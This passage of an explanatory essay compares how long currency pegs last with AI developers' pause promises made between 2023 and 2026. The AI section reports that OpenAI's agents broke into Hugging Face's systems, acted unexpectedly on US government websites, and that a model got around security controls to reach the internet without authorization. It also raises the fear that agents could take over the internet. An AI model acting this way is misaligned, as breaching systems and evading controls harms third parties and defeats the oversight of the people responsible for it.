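Large reserves, good bank regulation and strict adherence to currency board rules are not enough to preserve a currency board, since Argentina's collapsed even though it matched or beat Hong Kong's on all three measures in the table. They may still be necessary. Hong Kong's banks, unlike Argentina's, had not lent heavily to a government that could not pay.

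Hong Kong's lack of public debt seems particularly important. The government had almost nothing to refinance, so it avoided the danger in Obstfeld's debt model, where doubts about a peg make public debt more expensive. It could also pay for its deficit and its share purchases out of savings.

Flexible wages and prices also helped, as Hong Kong's prices fell about twice as fast as Argentina's. But this flexibility required public tolerance, because people had to accept lower pay for six years. A government that depended on voters might not have lasted that long. A committee chose Hong Kong's chief executive, so voters could not remove him for keeping the peg, whereas British ministers in 1992 had to consider homeowners with mortgages.

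Beijing's support is the hardest influence to measure. In March 1998 the Chinese premier, Zhu Rongji, promised to protect Hong Kong "at all costs". That month Yam spoke of a standing offer to use the mainland's reserves, then US$140 billion. A promise like this can work without anyone spending money, if speculators believe it. Sterling's exit shows that such promises can fail when the supporter's interests change, but China had strong reasons to keep this one. It had recovered Hong Kong only the year before, and had told Britain in 1982 that the Hong Kong dollar would remain in use and convertible. Beijing's intentions had helped cause the panic of 1983, so its support removed a major source of doubt as well as adding reserves.

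Hong Kong's record alone cannot show how much each of these factors contributed. Adding Argentina narrows the list, but the two still differ in debt, wages, politics and outside support, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences. Hong Kong's record does show that a currency board can survive a severe recession with falling prices, even without a statute fixing the rate for bank balances or enough reserves to pay out every deposit.

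### Arguments for ending the link

The main objection to the link today is that American interest rates often do not suit Hong Kong. Its economy depends heavily on mainland China, so it may need lower rates when the Federal Reserve is raising them. Yam himself argued in 2012, after leaving the HKMA, that Hong Kong should review the link and consider alternatives. In November 2022 the American investor Bill Ackman said he was betting against the peg because it no longer made sense for Hong Kong.

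John Tsang, a later financial secretary, and Greenwood, the economist who proposed the link in 1983, reply in *30 years on, Hong Kong's dollar peg is still a star performer* that the alternatives are worse. They argue that a floating rate would not protect such an open economy from volatility, and that the renminbi is far from ready to serve as an international currency. The IMF has also repeatedly endorsed the link, according to the HKMA's *On the operation of the Linked Exchange Rate System* (2023).

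The critics are right about the mismatch, but that does not mean the peg will break. It survived a much worse mismatch after 1997. The problem was also mild in 2026, since the September increase came about a month after the government reported economic growth of 5.1%. The defenders argue more convincingly that the peg has no good replacement than that floating would be harmful, because Hong Kong last floated its currency when it had no central bank.

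## Cross-country statistics on how long pegs last and how they end

Sterling, the Argentine peso and the Hong Kong dollar are three of several hundred pegs since the early 1970s. Economists have used this larger record to study how long pegs usually last, whether firmer promises last longer, and what happens to countries that leave a peg.

### How long pegs last

Obstfeld and Rogoff wrote in *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates* that "literally only a handful" of countries had kept a tightly fixed rate for five years or more, not counting small tourism economies, oil sheikdoms and highly dependent principalities.

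Klein and Shambaugh (2006), in *The Nature of Exchange Rate Regimes*, reached a more favourable result with data on 125 countries from 1973 to 2004. They counted a country as having a peg in a calendar year if its month-end exchange rate stayed within 2% of a central value throughout that year, regardless of its government's stated policy. By this definition there were 398 separate pegs, of which 44% lasted only one year and 30% lasted at least five.

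Obstfeld and Rogoff's figure was low partly because they left out more small countries, but mainly because they were writing in 1995, just after crises in Europe, Mexico and French-speaking Africa had ended many old pegs. From 1994 to 1998 an average of only 17 countries had pegs at least five years old. By 2000 there were 36, slightly above the average of 32 for the whole period. This recovery is less impressive than it looks, because 13 of the 36 were African countries that used the CFA franc and had all devalued together in 1994, and four had joined the euro. The 36 also included Argentina, whose peg collapsed little more than a year later.

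Estimates of how long a typical peg lasts depend heavily on what counts as its end. Aşıcı, Ivanova and Wyplosz (2005), in *How to Exit From Fixed Exchange Rate Regimes?*, report results from two other studies. Klein and Marion (1997), who studied Latin America and the Caribbean, counted every devaluation as the end of a peg. Husain, Mody and Rogoff (2004) measured how long a country kept the same general type of exchange rate policy, even if it devalued during that time.

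| Study | What ends a peg | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Klein and Marion | A devaluation or a change of policy | Median of 10 months |
| Klein and Shambaugh | Leaving the 2% band | Median of 2 years, average of 4.7 |
| Husain, Mody and Rogoff | A change of policy | Average of about 8 years in emerging markets |

Klein and Shambaugh counted only pegs that lasted a full calendar year, so their median could not have been as short as 10 months. The first two rows are more useful for judging whether today's rate will hold, and the third for judging whether the government will still be pegging its currency at some rate.

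### Why old pegs seem safer

Nearly half of all pegs failed within about a year, but the pegs in force at any one time were fairly durable. Of the countries with a peg in a given year, 82% still had it a year later, and 55% kept it without a break for the next five years.

Both sets of figures can be true because long pegs account for more of the years in which a peg is in force. Suppose one country keeps a peg for 20 years while another starts ten pegs that last a year each. Ten of the eleven pegs fail quickly, but the long one accounts for 20 of the 30 pegged years. An importer signing a contract should therefore give more weight to the 82% figure than to the high failure rate of new pegs.

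The longer a peg had lasted, the more likely it was to survive another year. Only 56% of pegs reached a second year, but 71% of those reached a third, and after three years the chance of lasting another year was above 85%. Pegs may grow stronger with age, perhaps because a government builds a reputation it does not want to lose. The pattern could also arise because weak pegs break early, leaving mostly strong ones in the later years.

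A made-up example shows how large a fall in risk the second explanation can produce. Suppose half of all governments are firm, with a 5% chance of breaking a peg each year, and half are weak, with a 60% chance. In the first year, 33% of the pegs break. Most of the surviving pegs belong to firm governments, so the share that breaks falls to 21% in the second year and 13% in the third, although no government has become firmer. Klein and Shambaugh found that the risk still fell with age after they controlled for the length of the previous float and whether the country was industrialized. Their estimate implies that the risk is about 30% lower in the tenth year than in the first. But they had no measure of how firm each government was, so sorting may account for much of this fall too.

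Governments that lose a peg often adopt another one soon, but the new peg may be at a different rate. Fewer than half of the floats in Klein and Shambaugh's data lasted three years, and a float was usually shorter if the peg before it had been long. If a government devalued once and then held the new rate, Klein and Shambaugh counted a broken peg, a year of floating and then a new peg. The government is still pegging its currency, but anyone who relied on the old rate has lost money.

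### How currency boards compare

The number of currency boards fell from 38 in 1960 to 9 by the late 1980s, then rose to 14 in 1998, according to Enoch and Gulde (1998) in *Are Currency Boards a Cure for All Monetary Problems?* Most of the earlier boards had not failed. Ghosh, Gulde and Wolf (2000) report in *Currency boards* that countries gave them up mainly for political reasons as they became independent, and that the exits were usually uneventful.

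Enoch and Gulde wrote that no crisis had yet forced a country to abandon a currency board. Six of the 14 members on their list shared one central bank in the eastern Caribbean, so the list contained only nine separate boards.

| Board | Began | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Djibouti | 1949 | Still in operation |
| Eastern Caribbean (six countries) | 1965 | Still in operation |
| Brunei | 1967 | Still in operation |
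| Hong Kong | 1983 | Still in operation |
| Argentina | 1991 | Collapsed in January 2002 |
| Estonia | 1992 | Adopted the euro in January 2011 |
| Lithuania | 1994 | Adopted the euro in January 2015 |
| Bulgaria | 1997 | Adopted the euro in January 2026 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 1997 | Still in operation |

Estonia, Lithuania and Bulgaria all switched to the euro at the rate their currency boards had maintained, so people who held the old currency lost nothing. Neither Estonia nor Lithuania devalued in 2009, even though output fell by about 15% in both. The prospect of joining the euro gave them a reason to keep the peg and a way to end the board without breaking their promise. Argentina had no comparable option, since it would have had to adopt the dollar alone.

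From the end of 1998 these nine boards operated for about 200 years combined, and one collapsed. That is a failure rate of roughly 0.5% a year, while about 18% of the pegs in Klein and Shambaugh's data ended each year. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because a fairly small exchange rate movement was enough to end a peg in their data, but the gap is far too large for this difference to explain.

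Hanke counts about 70 currency boards in history and says none failed. He leaves out Argentina because he does not consider its system a true currency board. Most of the boards he counts were colonial and depended on decisions by the colonial power as well as the local government, so they provide little evidence of what an independent government will do in a recession.

Boards also have a better record on inflation. Enoch and Gulde describe a comparison of all IMF members over more than 25 years, in which currency boards lowered inflation by about 3.5 percentage points a year relative to other fixed rates. They attribute this to confidence, since people were willing to hold more of a currency they could always exchange. In *Exchange Rate Regimes and Inflation* (2003), Bleaney and Francisco found that currency boards and shared currencies reduced inflation in a large sample of developing countries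 from 1984 to 2000, but found no evidence of a similar benefit from softer pegs.

The evidence on growth is weaker. Ghosh and colleagues found that growth was faster but more volatile under currency boards, and warned that the faster growth might be a rebound from a slump. Wolf, Ghosh and colleagues (2009), writing after Argentina's board collapsed, claim only that boards do not seem to slow growth or make countries much more vulnerable to crises.

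### Which countries choose a board

The low failure rate of currency boards does not show how much protection a board gives, because of what economists call the selection problem. Countries that choose a board differ from countries that do not, and those differences may affect whether a peg survives.

Suppose a currency board and an ordinary peg are equally easy to break. Of 100 countries, 20 have sound budgets and banks, and each has a 10% chance of losing its peg within ten years. The other 80 have weak budgets and banks, and each has a 60% chance. Ten countries adopt boards, nine of them from the sound group.

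| | Sound countries | Weak countries | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency boards | 9 | 1 | 1.5 | 15% |
| Ordinary pegs | 11 | 79 | 48.5 | 54% |

A comparison of failure rates would suggest that boards prevent most collapses, although in this example they prevent none.

Something like this probably happens in practice. Enoch and Gulde advise countries to build a consensus, change their laws and repair weak banks before they set up a board. A government that can do this would probably be good at keeping an ordinary peg too. Most boards have also been in small economies, which seem less likely to leave any kind of peg.

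Selection can also make currency boards look worse than they are. Argentina and Bulgaria adopted theirs after very high inflation had destroyed confidence in their currencies, and an ordinary peg might have failed there within months.

Some researchers have tried to correct for selection when measuring inflation. In an earlier paper, *Currency Boards* (1998), Ghosh, Gulde and Wolf allowed for the possibility that countries with low inflation are more likely to choose a board, and still found lower inflation under boards. Arvai and Duque Gabriel's 2024 study, with data up to 2019, makes a similar correction for pegs in general. Neither study measures how much longer a peg lasts because it is a board. Nine modern boards and one collapse are too little data for a reliable answer, though it would be surprising if the law and the extra reserves made no difference.

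### Leaving late

According to the IMF, a large share of the exits from pegs to flexible rates between 1990 and 2002 were disorderly, meaning that the currency fell sharply.

Aşıcı and colleagues studied 57 exits from pegs between 1975 and 2001 in a sample of 128 countries. They compared each currency's value six months before and six months after the exit, and output in the year before and the year after. The median currency lost about 36% of its value (45 points on the logarithmic scale they use). Output relative to its trend fell by a median of 4.6 percentage points, but rose by 0.8 points in comparable periods when countries kept their pegs.

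The currency fell further when it had been overvalued, inflation was high, the economy was already in recession and American interest rates were rising. Shrinking reserves also seemed to deepen the fall, though this result was less robust. Capital controls made exits more likely but less damaging, perhaps because they encourage governments to put off adjusting the exchange rate but slow the outflow once the adjustment comes. Balanced budgets and current accounts, which many economists recommend as preparation, made little measurable difference.

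Output fell more after a long peg ended than after a short one did. Old pegs are less likely to break, but seem to do more harm when they break. One possible reason is that people borrow and sign contracts assuming that an old peg will last, as they did in Argentina.

Aşıcı and colleagues conclude that governments tend to wait too long to leave a peg, and that the best time to leave is when conditions at home and abroad are good. In the earlier case studies in *Exit Strategies* (Eichengreen, Ötker and colleagues, 1998), exits were also more likely to go smoothly when the economy and the banks were sound and foreign money was flowing in. Argentina had these conditions in 1996 and 1997, but its government kept the peg.

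The advice relies on a sample of exits, which leaves out governments that waited and kept their pegs, as Hong Kong did through the recession of 1998 and Argentina did in 1995. Aşıcı and colleagues partly deal with this by estimating how likely each country was to leave and adjusting their results accordingly. This makes the comparison between early and late exits fairer, but it doesn't show how often a government under pressure would have done better to hold on.

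Aşıcı and colleagues found that exits from pegs range continuously from orderly to disorderly, with no clear gap between the two. Many researchers separate them at a 25% fall in the currency. Studies that do this may reach misleading conclusions, because they put exits with a 24% fall and a 26% fall in opposite groups even though the two are much alike.

### Elections and exporters

Part of the delay is political. In *Sustaining Fixed Rates*, Blomberg, Frieden and Stein (2005) examined how long Latin American governments kept their exchange rate arrangements between 1960 and 1994. A government was more likely to keep a fixed rate as an election approached, and less likely to keep it if a large part of the economy faced international competition.

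Both results are consistent with who gains and who loses from a devaluation. A devaluation raises the price of imports for every voter, so a government would rather wait until after an election. Exporters and firms that compete with imports gain from a cheaper currency and may lobby for one. Mexico devalued in December 1994, four months after a presidential election, and Brazil let its currency float in January 1999, three months after its president won a second term.

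In Latin America, pegs seem to have been in more danger after elections than before them, although Krugman had listed an approaching election among the things that can gradually weaken a peg. After the vote, devaluing did a government less political harm, while the economic pressure that had built up during the campaign remained. So an investor who sees a government defend its peg fiercely before an election learns little about what it will do a few months later.

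### Testing for self-fulfilling crises

Large samples might also help resolve the dispute between Krugman and Obstfeld over whether doubt alone can break a peg. If only bad fundamentals cause crises, a country's fundamentals should look worse before an attack than at other times.

*Models of Currency Crises* (Glick and Hutchison, 2013) describes two main ways to define a currency crisis. The first counts only large falls in a currency's value. With a threshold of 30%, there were 201 crises between 1975 and 2007. This approach misses failed attacks, such as the one on Hong Kong in 1998. The second uses an index of market pressure, like the one Eichengreen and Naef built for 1992, and counts any unusually high value as a crisis.

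Studies use different cutoffs for "unusually high." Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz set theirs at one and a half standard deviations above the average, where a standard deviation measures how widely the index normally varies. Others use three. If the index followed a bell curve, the lower cutoff would pick out about one observation in 15 and the higher one about one in 740. Real crises are more common than a bell curve implies, so the actual difference is smaller, but two studies of the same countries can still cover quite different events.

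Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz applied their index to 22 countries from 1967 to 1992. Outside the Exchange Rate Mechanism, crises tended to follow looser monetary and budget policies, but within it they found few significant differences in fundamentals between crises and calm periods. They took this as a sign that some attacks within the mechanism may have been self-fulfilling. But every member faced high German interest rates in 1992, and a comparison of each country's own budget and inflation figures could easily miss that pressure.

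Jeanne (1997) tested more directly whether the French franc was in the zone of multiple equilibria in 1992 and 1993, and whether expectations jumped in that period by more than fundamentals could explain. He found some evidence for both. This fits Obstfeld's view of France, but the jump may look unexplained only because investors knew something the model left out.

### How well economists can predict crises

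Glick and Hutchison report that countries with pegs or other fairly rigid exchange rates are more prone to currency crises than countries with floating rates, especially developing and emerging economies open to foreign capital. Aşıcı and colleagues found that a country is more likely to leave its peg when its currency is overvalued, its reserves are falling, or other countries have recently left theirs.

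Forecasting the year of a crisis is much harder. Andrew Berg and Catherine Pattillo tested how useful three models proposed before 1997 would have been in late 1996, just before the Asian crises. Two gave no useful forecasts, and the third gave some information but was not reliable.

Even a good model would raise many false alarms, because crises are rare. Suppose crises occur in 5% of years, and a model predicts 70% of them but also raises a false alarm in 15% of calm years. Over 1,000 country-years, it would correctly predict 35 of the 50 crises and raise about 142 false alarms. About four out of five warnings would be false, so a government that abandoned its peg at every warning would usually do so unnecessarily.

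Flood and Marion conclude that some crises may be particularly hard to predict with the usual methods. Crises that depend on a shift in expectations are obvious candidates, since the fundamentals may look the same in the month before an attack as they did a year earlier. A better model would not entirely solve the problem, because investors who trusted its warnings would sell immediately, and the attack would come before the forecast date.

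## The record of AI developers' pause promises, 2023 to 2026

Economists can study hundreds of pegs, but the record of pause promises covers only a few AI developers and begins in September 2023. That month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework. Safety frameworks are documents in which developers say what they will do as their models reach dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar frameworks.

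### Anthropic's promise of 2023

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could help substantially with making biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. Level 2 applied to the models of 2023, and level 3 to more dangerous ones.

The pause promise followed from these commitments. If Anthropic could train more capable models before it had the safeguards they required, it would stop training or delay release until the safeguards were ready. For example, if tests during a training run showed that a model needed level 3 safeguards and Anthropic's computers were not yet secure enough, Anthropic would have to stop the run, even if its rivals carried on.

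Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached a threshold. It promised to run tests each time the effective computing power used in training grew fourfold, and at least every three months. A year later it reviewed its own compliance. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses, including a round of tests that was three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and they do look minor, but it was assessing its own conduct. It also lengthened the interval between tests to six months.

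Anthropic could also change the policy if its board approved the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. The company had to publish any change before acting on it. The 2023 text allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent catastrophe.

In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader escape clause. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

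The promise was least clear for the most dangerous models. Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined because it struggled to specify safeguards for models several generations away, so nobody could tell how demanding a promise to wait for those safeguards would be.

Level 3 was the only higher level that Anthropic put into practice. In May 2025 it could not rule out that its newest model needed level 3 safeguards, so it activated them as a precaution. The safeguards were ready, so it did not have to pause. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had amended the level 3 security standard. The standard had not required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. The change was narrow, but it made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to do so.

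### What version 3.0 changed

By early 2026 Anthropic was close to another threshold, at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. On 24 February it replaced the policy with version 3.0.

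The new version lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other developers do, and separately lists those it believes the whole industry should adopt. The most demanding safeguards are now in the second list. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it could not meet the safeguards for a more capable model. Now it can publish the gap between its own safeguards and its recommendations and continue.

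A Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports replaced the old commitments. The Roadmap sets goals for security and other safety work, which Anthropic (2026) describes in its announcement of version 3.0 as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards", not hard commitments. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from the company's models. Outside experts must review them in certain circumstances, which did not yet apply to the models of February 2026.

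A weaker pause promise remains in an appendix on competitors. According to TIME, Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The promise to delay would not apply if Anthropic were level with a rival or slightly behind, however great the danger.

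Anthropic gives three reasons for the change:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
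- Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have defined levels 4 and 5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

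Competition was also part of the explanation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

The company revised the policy three more times that spring. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause "in any circumstances" where it deems a pause appropriate. It already had that freedom, and the clarification did not oblige it to pause in any situation. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, changed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons but did not restore the old promise.

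### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

TIME described the revision as Anthropic dropping its flagship safety pledge, and critics regard it as a broken promise. Their best evidence is Anthropic's own explanation. The 2023 policy called for a pause if the company could not meet the required safeguards, but in 2026 the company cited the difficulty of meeting them as a reason to change the policy. It had recognized from the start that it probably could not meet some of the later requirements alone, and had hoped that governments would help by then. When they did not, it gave up the requirement instead of preparing to pause.

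Chris Painter of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had a different concern. He told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger might grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Defenders reply that if one company paused, less careful ones would carry on development. Roger Dearnaley gives a numerical example in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose Anthropic believes there is an 80% chance that things will go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then lowers the chance by 20 percentage points.

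The answer changes if a pause might persuade others to slow down. If a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, Anthropic should stop if it saw more than a 57% chance that the others would follow. Dearnaley's argument depends on how much influence a pause would have, which nobody has measured. It also depends on Anthropic being right that it is safer than its rivals, a belief that would lead every developer to continue if each held it about itself.

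Anthropic stayed within the rules of its policy, which allowed amendments, and it made this one openly. It also made the change before declaring that any model had passed a threshold that would have required a pause. But people who had relied on the promise could no longer count on Anthropic to stop even if its competitors did not. Defenders have a good case that the promise was unworkable for one company, but this does not show that Anthropic kept it. It is a reason to think the company should have made a narrower promise in 2023.

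### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind may do if a rival goes ahead

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has included a clause about competitors since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

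These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause, and a rival's release is easier to observe than its internal progress towards a threshold. But OpenAI decides whether each condition is met, and a developer losing customers to a less careful competitor has a strong reason to decide that it is.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describe some of the company's safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless all comparable developers adopted them. Google DeepMind may wait for its rivals to act before it applies these safeguards at all, whereas OpenAI's requirements stay in force until a rival proceeds without similar ones. If every developer took Google DeepMind's position, none would have to adopt the safeguards first.

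Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks of this kind. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. Publication makes it harder for developers to change their commitments quietly, but they still write most of those commitments themselves.

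### Staff warnings and OpenAI's first pauses

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,171 signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

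The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They did not promise that their own companies would slow down. Leo Gao, a signatory from OpenAI, wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

Earlier that month, during a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company halted development of its models after the attack became public.

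On 18 August, OpenAI gave a second reason for caution in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) while it strengthened its safeguards. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company moved resources towards safety.

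Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. A Critical model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical.

OpenAI has come closer than any other developer to carrying out a pause promise as written. With a model nearing a published threshold, it stopped a large training run while it improved its safeguards. But the threshold was only part of the reason, since the break-in at Hugging Face had already exposed the weakness of OpenAI's controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the time, so the company was revising its rules while applying them.

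### From pausing to pacing

In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable but equally badly controlled group of agents could cause catastrophic damage. He thought such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

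Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei called this access the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

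Amodei stressed that pacing meant companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm it, not that training would halt. This is easier to promise than a pause but harder to check, because a developer can say that almost any schedule is slower than it might have been.

White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other developers supported him, though policymakers' reactions were mixed. Curi, Mills and Fried's *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes similar appeals by OpenAI a few days earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought a greater focus on safety was worth the tradeoffs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He also backed independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping,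 according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced another pause in training its latest models. Reports differ on the cause. Condon writes that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes it to a model that got around security controls and accessed the internet without authorization.

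OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and only OpenAI could judge whether it had met that condition. Training restarted on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). If the 11-day figure is right, the pause began several days before the company announced it on about 25 September.

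The US government gave the idea of pacing limited support. In September President Donald Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence did advocate industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's outside evaluators. But the essay also asks for a law requiring such evaluators, so the accord evidently had not made them compulsory.

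The companies would also have to agree on a method. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. It predicted that a joint agreement among all the leading developers would be difficult.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company had recently decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend). Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

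Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on making models more capable to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if the work is not far enough along in January.

Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this wait at 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to keep AI systems from building ever more capable successors faster than people can follow.

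Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

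Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is describing what Anthropic loses from the delay and Lifland is estimating how much time everyone else gains. Lifland's figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and he thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the six-week delay. He would prefer an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations with China.

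Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is also a pause promise, though its only condition is the company's own belief, and he names no test for deciding the question.

Anthropic's circumstances were easier than they had been in February. It had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement and had a lot of new capital. OpenAI had also slowed down twice since the summer, and Dearnaley thought that Chinese developers were falling further behind. But competition was still strong, and Anthropic gave up some time it could have used. The delay shows that the company will accept a limited disadvantage when nothing forces it to. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it, which was the situation the 2023 promise was supposed to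 cover.

Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and at other times does not.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make this commitment.

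They also say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules are needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Who could check

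The table compares the main decisions.

| Decision | Had a model reached a published threshold? | Competition | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates level 3 safeguards, May 2025 | Possibly, and Anthropic acted as if it had | Strong, but the safeguards were affordable | Mainly Anthropic |
| Anthropic withdraws its pause promise, February 2026 | Not according to Anthropic, which found it increasingly hard to be sure | Strong, and part of the company's explanation | Anyone could compare the two texts |
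| OpenAI pauses its largest planned reinforcement learning run, August 2026 | Probably, and OpenAI confirmed it two weeks later | Strong | Mainly OpenAI |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September 2026 | The reported reason was an incident, not a threshold | Strong, though rivals were also calling for a slowdown | Mainly OpenAI |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Amodei cited none | Strong, though OpenAI had also slowed down | Anthropic and possibly its outside evaluators |

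Thresholds had less effect on pauses than the frameworks' designers had hoped. OpenAI's stops followed alarming incidents at least as much as test results, and Anthropic's delay followed a standard it had only recently set for itself. The tests were part of the problem, because a developer that cannot tell whether its model has crossed a threshold can hardly promise to stop there, and outsiders cannot easily say that it should have stopped.

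A pause is also hard to confirm. Anthropic announced its delay on the last day of November, presumably after the original start date had passed, and outsiders had no published schedule to compare it with. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one group of models and was using the time and computing power for later stages of their training. Another replied that an employee would expose such a deception. Dearnaley pointed to the transfer of staff, which is costly and harder to fake than a change of date.

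Anthropic has begun to admit evaluators, who could settle such questions if they can see what its computers are doing and are free to publish what they find. By the end of November, Amodei had named only Anthropic as having started this work.

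## Whether the exchange-rate evidence carries over to pause promises

Anthropic gave up its pause promise in February 2026 partly because of competition, but OpenAI stopped a large training run six months later under competition that was just as strong. The crisis models suggest an argument about when such promises fail:

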